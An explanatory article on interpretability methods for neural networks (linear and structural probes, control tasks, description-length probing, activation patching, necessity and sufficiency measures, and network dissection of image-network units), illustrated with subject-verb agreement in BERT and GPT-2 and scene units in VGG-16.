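# Probing, causal probing and causal tracing in language models

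## What it means to locate something inside a neural network

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the network can read every number inside it, but the numbers carry no labels, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers therefore often try to locate the neuron, layer or module that holds a fact, registers a grammatical property or produces a behaviour. Probing, causal probing and causal tracing are three families of experiment with this aim. In probing, researchers train a small classifier (a probe) to predict a property from the network's internal numbers. In causal probing, they erase or change the property inside the network and measure how the output changes. In causal tracing, they corrupt the input and then restore internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

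*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how researchers first asked whether a network encodes a property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often describe purely correlational evidence in causal terms.

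*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) matched single units in image networks to visual concepts such as trees and snow, then switched units off and measured how the networks' output changed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from the internal states of the language model BERT and measured how well the model still predicted words.

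### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of vectors. To continue "The key to the cabinets", for example, a model has to choose between "is" and "are". The right choice depends on "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" is closer to the verb.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers; in the largest version, each has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation.

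Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Both blocks add their results to the vector already there:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a block adds to it stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

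An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes a head's output at position i as the sum over positions j of a(i,j) · x(j) · W, where x(j) is the hidden state at position j. The weight a(i,j) sets how much position j contributes, and the matrix W sets which part of that hidden state the head copies and in what form. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. For "key" to influence the word after "cabinets", at least one head has to move the information that "key" is singular to a later position.

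The MLP block handles each position separately. It computes g(x · W_in) · W_out, which means it multiplies the hidden state x by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the MLP neurons, and each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Pythia-1b, an open model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers, has 8,192 MLP neurons in every layer.

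After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so a researcher can compare the probability of "is" with that of "are". Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits split into a direct contribution from each head and each MLP block. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing what a later block computes.

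In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so by the last layer the hidden state at "cabinets" must contain all the information the model uses to predict the verb. BERT is a masked model, which uses the text on both sides to predict a word that has been replaced by a special mask token, as in "The key to the cabinets ___ rusty". The mask token carries no grammatical number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that number information at the masked position starts at zero and builds up over the first seven of BERT's 12 layers. But when the verb is visible, its hidden state contains its number from the start. A probe that succeeds on ordinary text may therefore reveal little about the states from which BERT has to predict a verb.

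### Units and directions

The smallest place to look for a property is a unit, or neuron, which is one coordinate of a layer's activations or one convolutional filter in an image network. Usage varies. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values inside an MLP block and "unit" for coordinates elsewhere, while *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends "unit" to any single number computed from the input.

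A network can also encode a property along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, even when no single unit encodes it. Suppose two units in a hidden state take the values (3, −1) and (−1, 3) for two singular subjects, and (1, −3) and (−3, 1) for two plural ones. No threshold on either unit separates singular from plural, but their sum is 2 for both singular subjects and −2 for both plural ones.

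Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases in the residual stream. One could rotate all its vectors and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates have no special status. The same rotation would change the output of MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A neuron is therefore a more plausible place to find a single concept, though Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that networks spread features over many neurons and that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

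### Four claims about "is" and "are"

A researcher who announces the location of grammatical number in a model could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it says about number agreement | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The subject's number is predictable from this hidden state | Train a probe on recorded hidden states |
| Use | The choice of verb depends on that information | Erase or reverse number in the hidden state |
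| Necessity or sufficiency | The choice fails without this component, or follows it | Ablate the component, or swap its activation |
| Whole computation | These steps, connected in this way, lead from subject to verb | Test each step and each connection |

Only the claim of presence can rest on observation alone, which means recording activations without changing the model. The other claims need intervention, which means changing something inside the model and rerunning it. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) intervened at the finest scale, a single neuron. They kept the sentence unchanged, set the neuron to the value it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular (or the reverse), and measured how the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms shifted.

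Joshi and colleagues place this distinction on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Observation shows that two things go together, and intervention shows what happens on average when one of them changes. The top rung is the counterfactual, which is what this particular input would have produced if one internal state had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a hidden state predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier state could affect both the hidden state and the output by separate routes. If changing the hidden state changes refusal, the researcher may report that effect for the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

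A probe can predict grammatical number from BERT's representations using directions that the model does not rely on. Lasri and colleagues distinguish a functional encoding, which the model uses, from a spurious one, which only a probe exploits. A property has to be extractable for the model to use it, but extractability does not imply use. They trained one linear probe on nouns and verbs together, and it predicted number almost perfectly. Erasing the directions this probe found impaired BERT's subject-verb agreement when done at the subject noun, but had little effect when done at the masked verb. Directions learned from nouns alone had no effect at the verb, and directions learned from verbs alone had none at the noun. BERT therefore encodes number differently in the two places, which the joint probe's accuracy did not reveal.

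Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the encoded number of the subject instead of erasing it. They identified eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects and moved BERT's hidden states to the opposite side along them. Reversal has an advantage over erasure because accuracy near zero shows that the opposite number has replaced the original, whereas accuracy near 50% would show only that information was missing. BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb was 91.7% before the change. After a change to all positions at layer 8, its error rate was 84.6%, which is strong evidence that BERT uses these directions to choose the verb.

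In the same experiment, the location of the number information depended on the layer and on the sentence. When Hao and Linzen changed only the subject's hidden state at layer 8, accuracy fell no further than 57.5%. In sentences where the subject was the only clue to number, changing only its hidden state in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. In sentences with a second clue, such as "The author that admires the teachers", the same change had no effect. By layer 12, the information that mattered was at the masked verb. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that a failed reversal would have proved little, because BERT might use an encoding that their method cannot find.

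### Necessity and sufficiency

Claims about a component, such as a head or a group of neurons, need a measure of how far the output moves. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". For the singular sentence, the agreement gap G is the logarithm of p("is") / p("are"), averaged over many pairs. It is positive when the model favours the correct verb. They then define two quantities for a component C:

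necessity = (G − G with C ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with C swapped) / (G − G of the plural sentence)

Ablation here means replacing C's activation with its average over many sentences. Swapping means replacing it with C's activation from the plural sentence while the input stays singular. A necessity score of 1 means that ablating C removes the model's preference, and a sufficiency score of 1 means that swapping C has the same effect as swapping the subject noun.

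The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the gap is 3.5 for the singular sentence and −3.5 for the plural one. If ablating a head lowers the gap to 3.15, its necessity is 0.35 / 3.5, or 0.1. If swapping it moves the gap to −2.1, its sufficiency is 5.6 / 7, or 0.8. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would call the head either dispensable or the main carrier of number, depending on which one they ran.

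Redundancy can produce this pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with logic gates. If a neuron favours "is" when either of two heads sends a singular signal (an OR gate), corrupting one head changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring either head in a corrupted run brings back the right verb. If the neuron needs both signals (an AND gate), corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one repairs nothing. Real models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation made an important head look much less important than it was.

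*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same separation mathematically. The effect of a swap depends on how much a component's activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on the activation on the current input. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. Subject-verb agreement may be a real example. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found that no single ablation substantially reduced agreement, and suggests that several parts of the model compute the subject's number redundantly.

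"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The rest of the model keeps running during a swap, so a high score does not mean that the component could do the task alone. Earlier components may also matter, because the inserted activation already reflects their computations. In the extreme case, swapping the entire hidden state at the final position after the last layer always produces the other verb, since the logits depend on nothing else. This result therefore provides no evidence about how information about grammatical number reached that position.

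### Why a part can matter without a known function

An ablation can damage a behaviour for many reasons because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, activations carry many kinds of information at once, and removing them hurts if *any* of that information was relevant. If ablating a head disrupts verb agreement, the head might carry the subject's number, signal that a verb comes next, or cancel something another head has added. Swapping activations between two sentences that differ only in the subject's number narrows the possibilities, because whatever the sentences share stays the same. The researcher then knows that the component responds to the difference and affects the verb, but still has to find out what it computes.

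*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) illustrates the gap between finding a component and knowing what it does. Some attention heads in the circuit (the components the study singles out for the behaviour) attend strongly from the verb to the subject, which suggests a role. Others attend mostly to their own position, or evenly across the sentence, whether or not the subject and verb agree. These patterns give little idea of what those heads contribute, and the study describes its interpretation of the heads as inconclusive.

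A full account of the computation has to describe these functions and the links between them. For agreement, Yao and colleagues list three things a circuit must do: register the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching form. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes much of this process in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. One attention head in layer 13 adds the subject's number to the final position along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's MLP receives that signal and raises the scores of plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested the direction by extracting it from English sentences and adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to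 plural verbs.

This is far more specific than a successful probe or a single ablation, but it explains the later steps better than the earlier ones. The head in layer 13 attends broadly across the sentence instead of singling out the subject, and the representations of words between the subject and the verb gain information about the subject in the middle layers. It is still unclear how the model identifies the subject and in what form the subject's number reaches that head.

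## Evidence from probing classifiers

Presence is the easiest to test of the four claims a researcher might make about a property. Probes usually support it, since they recover parts of speech, syntax trees and many other properties with high accuracy. Researchers disagree about what that accuracy means.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher runs the model on many labelled examples and stores each hidden state h with its label y. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then assigns a probability to every possible label:

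p(y | h) = softmax(W h + b)

W has one row of weights per label, and b has one number per label. Training adjusts both to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label | h). The researcher then measures how often the probe's most probable label is correct on new examples. With two labels, the probe is equivalent to a single direction and a threshold. In the earlier two-unit example, the direction (1, 1) gives the hidden state (3, −1) a score of 2, so the probe assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88, to the subject being singular.

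In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear probe at each of 17 points in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each probe predicted the photograph's category. The error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block they measured, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It almost never rose from one block to the next, although the training objective depended only on the network's final output. They pooled each channel across the image to keep the probes small, so the early probes received little information about where anything was in the picture.

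They also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the network's random layers. A good probe score therefore does not show that training produced the encoding, and later studies usually include an untrained network for comparison.

### Parse trees as distances

Labels such as "noun" apply to single words, but syntax also relates words to each other. A dependency parse represents a sentence as a tree in which edges link each word to the word it depends on. In "The key to the cabinets works", one edge links the subject "key" to the verb "works", while the path from "cabinets" to "works" takes three edges, through "to" and "key". So "key" is closer to the verb in the tree, even though "cabinets" is closer in the sentence.

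Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain these distances. Their structural probe learns one matrix B and computes the squared distance between words i and j:

d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B to minimise the absolute difference between this squared distance and the number of edges between the two words, averaged over all pairs in a sentence. Squared distances can equal the edge counts in a tree. Suppose B maps "works" to (0, 0, 0), "key" to (1, 0, 0), "to" to (1, 1, 0) and "cabinets" to (1, 1, 1). The squared distances from "works" are then 1, 2 and 3, the same as the numbers of edges in the tree. To recover a whole tree, the researcher connects all the words using the set of edges with the smallest total distance.

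Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked parses, and measured the percentage of parse-tree edges their probe placed correctly.

| Source of the tree | Edges placed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo with an untrained contextual layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

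ELMo is a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. The untrained version starts from the same word vectors as the trained one, so the 17-point gap between them is better evidence that training encodes syntax than the 77% alone. The encoding is also compact. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could keep, accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024.

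A probe may predict tree distance from cues other than syntax. Words that are close in a sentence tend to be close in the tree, and meaning also helps, since chefs are more likely than stores to cook. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Maudslay and Cotterell trained syntactic probes on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes scored lower on the nonsense, which suggests that they had relied partly on meaning, but in most cases they still beat the baselines. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), by Diego-Simon and colleagues, still lists such confounds among the open problems.

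The training objective also affects a probe's score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same small set of parameters but was trained to predict the correct tree rather than every distance between words. The parser placed more edges correctly. An 82.5% score therefore depends on the probe as well as on BERT, and another probe of the same size can score differently on the same hidden states.

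### The pipeline claim

Probes at different layers can also show where information becomes available. Before neural networks were common, language software usually worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that information for these tasks appears across BERT's layers in the same order.

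They used edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). The probe receives the hidden states for one or two spans of text and predicts a label, such as "verb phrase" for "is a global brand" or "nominal subject" for the relation between "thing" and "is". Every task takes this form, so the same probe design works for all of them.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick located each task in two ways. In the first, a probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights, s(ℓ), during training. The average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), is the centre of gravity. In the second, they trained a series of probes, giving the first one only layer 0 (the embeddings), the next one layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

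expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose the scores with layers 0 to 4 are 70, 80, 88, 90 and 90. The improvements are 10, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (10 + 16 + 6 + 0) / 20, or 1.6. The formula ignores the information already in the embeddings (layer 0). A task with a score of 90 at layer 0 and a single improvement of 2 points at layer 4 would have an expected layer of 4, even though the embeddings already contained nearly all the information.

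On average, the tasks followed the traditional order in BERT, but often not in individual sentences. One exception was "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". By layers 2 to 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the thing being acted on. The probe for names first classified it as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the predicted part of speech of "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its predicted entity type from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5.

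The probes show only that the role of "toronto" became extractable before its corrected entity type. They don't establish that BERT used the role to correct the type. A pipeline also requires each stage to use the output of the one before, and Tenney and colleagues did not intervene on any stage to check this. Elazar and colleagues later re-examined the pipeline claim by erasing properties. Researchers still use the expected layer as a descriptive measure, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines it with the structural probe to track how syntax trees build up across layers.

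### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task from its training data instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its hidden state could memorise each word's usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for how much a probe memorises. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

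Suppose a test set contains "key" ten times, always as a noun, and "run" ten times, six times as a noun and four times as a verb. The control task assigns label A to "key" and label B to "run". Consider two extreme probes:

- One identifies the word and ignores everything else. It tags every "run" as a noun and gets 16 of 20 real labels right (80%). It gets all 20 control labels right, so its selectivity is −20 points.
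- The other detects only whether the hidden state encodes a noun or a verb. It gets all 20 real labels right. On the control task, its best strategy is to answer A for nouns and B for verbs, which is correct for ten cases of "key" and four of "run" (70%). Its selectivity is 30 points.

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo's first layer with the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. The MLP probes had one hidden layer.

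| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. With 1,024 inputs, it has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of that capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly disables some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

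The probes' errors support the same conclusion. The large MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined two features, the plural ending and proper-noun status, to draw a distinction that the representation itself may not encode.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part-of-speech tagging reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, a difference that had led several researchers to place part-of-speech information in the first. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can identify words more easily there, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. An untrained contextual layer reached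 96.3%, almost as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Simple probes can also miss information. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, the simplest probe, which was bilinear, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while an MLP scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate one was an MLP. They conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax trees.

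### Information that no layer can add

The argument for simple probes assumes that "encoded" means something like "easy to extract". Information theory has its own definition, and under it the results above look paradoxical. The mutual information I(T; R) between a property T and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A network computes each layer from the one before, and the data processing inequality states that such a step can lose information but never add any:

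I(T; layer 2) ≤ I(T; layer 1) ≤ I(T; input)

Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% to 31% through the layers of ResNet-50. To explain how error can fall when layers cannot add information about the input, they compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes in its image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. In their view, a network's layers make information easier to use, and a linear probe measures how easy it is to use.

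*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used the inequality to object to probing practice. If a probe is meant to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because a weak probe only underestimates it, and they have no reason to restrict themselves to linear probes. But the estimate reveals little about the model. As long as no two sentences produce the same hidden states, BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do. In this sense BERT encodes every property that the text determines, and so would an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct.

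A researcher who wants "encoded" to mean more than this has to define ease of extraction. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch without any help from the hidden states, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and n₁ examples in the first batch, the total is

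description length = n₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers all later examples and each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier batches. The better the predictions, and the sooner they become good, the shorter the message.

Encoding 1,000 binary labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe on one representation needs 100 examples before it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes 0.152 bits, and the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a probe on another representation needs 500 examples to become equally good, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152, or 576 bits. Both probes finish with the same accuracy, but the first has a shorter description length, which shows that the property was easier to extract from the first representation.

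Voita and Titov applied their measure, description length, to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Even where a probe's accuracy was similar on real and random labels, the random labels took far more bits to transmit. Description length also varied less than accuracy with the probe's size and random starting weights. The measure answers much of Pimentel and colleagues' objection, because description length can differ between layers that contain the same information. But it still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data, so it measures how easily a certain kind of learner can extract the information, and that learner may not resemble the model's later layers.

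### Encoded without being needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested the assumption that a model keeps an easily extracted property only if it helps with the task. They trained models on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They built training sets in which a property such as tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help a model choose between the three answers.

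Probes could still decode the property from the models' sentence representations. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings, and training on the task had not removed it. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that models encoded a property well above chance even when it appeared in the data as random noise.

Control tasks address a different gap, where the probe itself supplies the information. Here the hidden state does contain the information, but the model's task did not require it. A probe score is therefore evidence of what a model learned for its task only if the researcher also knows what a model would have encoded when the task did not require the information.

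### Predicting the hidden state from the property

Ordinary probe scores also don't measure how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the speech model wav2vec2. A probe identified the speaker from single moments of audio with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Both figures come from the best layer for that task and weight every class equally. The scores cannot show which property accounts for more of the representation, because the two tasks differ in their labels and difficulty.

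Their encoding probe reverses the prediction. It starts from a set of known properties and uses linear regression to reconstruct the hidden state. The measure of error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in hidden states that the regression fails to reproduce. The researcher then removes one group of properties, fits the regression again and calculates

contribution of a property = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all properties

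If the full set of properties leaves 40% unexplained, and removing syntax raises this to 45%, syntax contributes 5 points beyond the other properties. A property that only duplicates another contributes nothing, so the method separates correlated properties, unlike an ordinary probe.

In the basic version of wav2vec2, speaker identity contributed less to the reconstruction than either speech sounds or acoustic measurements such as pitch, despite its high decoding score. Shen and colleagues also trained a version to recognise speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variance that the regression could explain. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction there, although an ordinary probe could still decode them.

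For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared syntactic features, such as part of speech and position in the parse tree, with word vectors that ignore context. Removing either group increased the unexplained variance, which counts against the suspicion that syntax is decodable only because it correlates with particular words. The word vectors contributed more, but that ranking is less certain because a larger group of features can explain more variance. In the speech model, reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their contribution to about 57% of its original size.

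The method is purely observational, so it cannot show that a model uses a property, even one that explains much of the variance in its hidden states. A property that explains little of the variance could still determine the model's output if it is confined to a few directions. Hao and Linzen, for example, reversed BERT's choice of verb by changing eight directions in its 768-dimensional hidden states.

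### Inferring from low and high scores

A low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong kind of probe. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and replaced its usual linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, so the answer was available to its output layer, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues argue that standard transformers favour linear encodings because their attention heads and output layers read hidden states through linear maps, which may explain why linear probes work so often.

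A linear probe may also perform poorly because the researcher chose the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified the pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single fixed direction for "mine" cannot also separate black from white. The model had a linear encoding of a slightly different concept from the one first probed, which is why the first result looked like evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

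A low probing score supports only the conclusion that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not extract the property as the researcher defined it. The score is more informative when stronger probes and other definitions of the property also yield low scores, or when the same probe succeeds at another layer.

A high score on new examples shows that the property can be decoded from those hidden states. If the same probe does much worse on an untrained network, training probably made the property easier to extract. If it does poorly on random labels, it is less likely to have scored well by memorising words, though it may still rely on correlated properties. None of these checks shows that later layers use the information. Lee and colleagues also distinguish measuring a concept along a direction from changing it along that direction, and a separate test is needed to show whether a probe's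 direction can steer a model's behaviour.

For some purposes, decodability is all that matters. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. If a probe can identify speakers from a speech model's hidden states, anyone with access to those states could do the same, whether or not the model uses the information.

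## Evidence from single units in image networks

A probe reads a whole hidden state at once and does not change the network. Bau and colleagues instead examined units one at a time in networks that classify or generate photographs, then switched some units off to see what the networks could no longer do. Image networks suit this approach because researchers can see where in a picture a unit is active and compare that area with the objects there.

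### How network dissection labels a unit

The classifier is VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its training set, Places365, contains 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories, such as "ski resort" and "runway". The network correctly classifies 53.3% of new photographs, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

Each unit, or convolutional filter, applies the same weights across the whole image, so it has an activation at every position. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 grid of activations. Bau and colleagues labelled them with a procedure called network dissection:

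1. Run the network on photographs from outside the training set, record the unit's activations and enlarge each grid to the size of the photograph.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all photographs. The unit counts as active wherever it is above this threshold.
3. Run a separate segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts (objects, parts of objects, materials and colours).
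4. Measure how well the unit's active area overlaps with each concept, and label the unit with the best match.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels where the unit is active *and* the concept is present / pixels where at least one of these is true

Suppose the unit is active on 10,000 pixels in the photographs, airplanes cover 6,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 3,000 / (10,000 + 6,000 − 3,000), or about 23%.

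Bau and colleagues counted any IoU of at least 4% as a match, which is lenient. Each unit is active on only 1% of all pixels. If a concept also covers 1% of pixels, a unit passes when about 8% of its active area falls on the concept, compared with 1% by chance. The fixed threshold also excludes any concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels, because the unit's active area is then less than 4% of the concept's area.

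In the last convolutional layer, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25). Unit 150 in the last layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no label for airplanes. Bau and colleagues checked this unit on ImageNet, a separate dataset in which two of the 1,000 object categories are airplanes. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 85.6%.

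The unit responds to airplanes, but it is not a reliable airplane detector. If it were equally accurate on images with and without airplanes, its activation would exceed the threshold on 14.4% of images of other objects. Other objects make up 998 of the 1,000 categories, so only about one in 85 of the images that push it above the threshold would show an airplane.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, tested whether any direction in a layer would match some concept, given how many concepts there were to choose from. It used an older network, AlexNet, and applied a random rotation to the activations of 256 units. This replaced each unit with a weighted combination of all of them and kept all the information. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual units therefore have a special status in this layer, unlike the coordinates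 of a transformer's residual stream.

### Switching units off in the classifier

A match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation. To test whether VGG-16 uses its units, Bau and colleagues set a unit's output to zero at every image location, without retraining the network, and measured how well the network could still tell one scene category from the rest. The test gives equal weight to the chosen category and to all the others combined, so guessing scores 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on training photographs, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new photographs.

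The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the rest (%) | All 365 categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0 | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The intact network's accuracy is 31.4 points above chance, and removing four units lowers it by 17.4 points. The pattern holds for the other categories. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each category, accuracy on that category fell to 53.0% on average. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points on average.

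The 77.7% and 2.1% scores are compatible because they come from very different tests. A network that recognised 75.4% of ski resorts and mistook 20% of other scenes for them would score 77.7% on the two-way test. The full validation set has 100 ski resorts and 36,400 other photographs, so the same network would recognise about 75 ski resorts and mistake 7,280 other photographs for them. The 20 units are enough to distinguish ski resorts from a typical other scene, but far from enough to choose among 365 categories.

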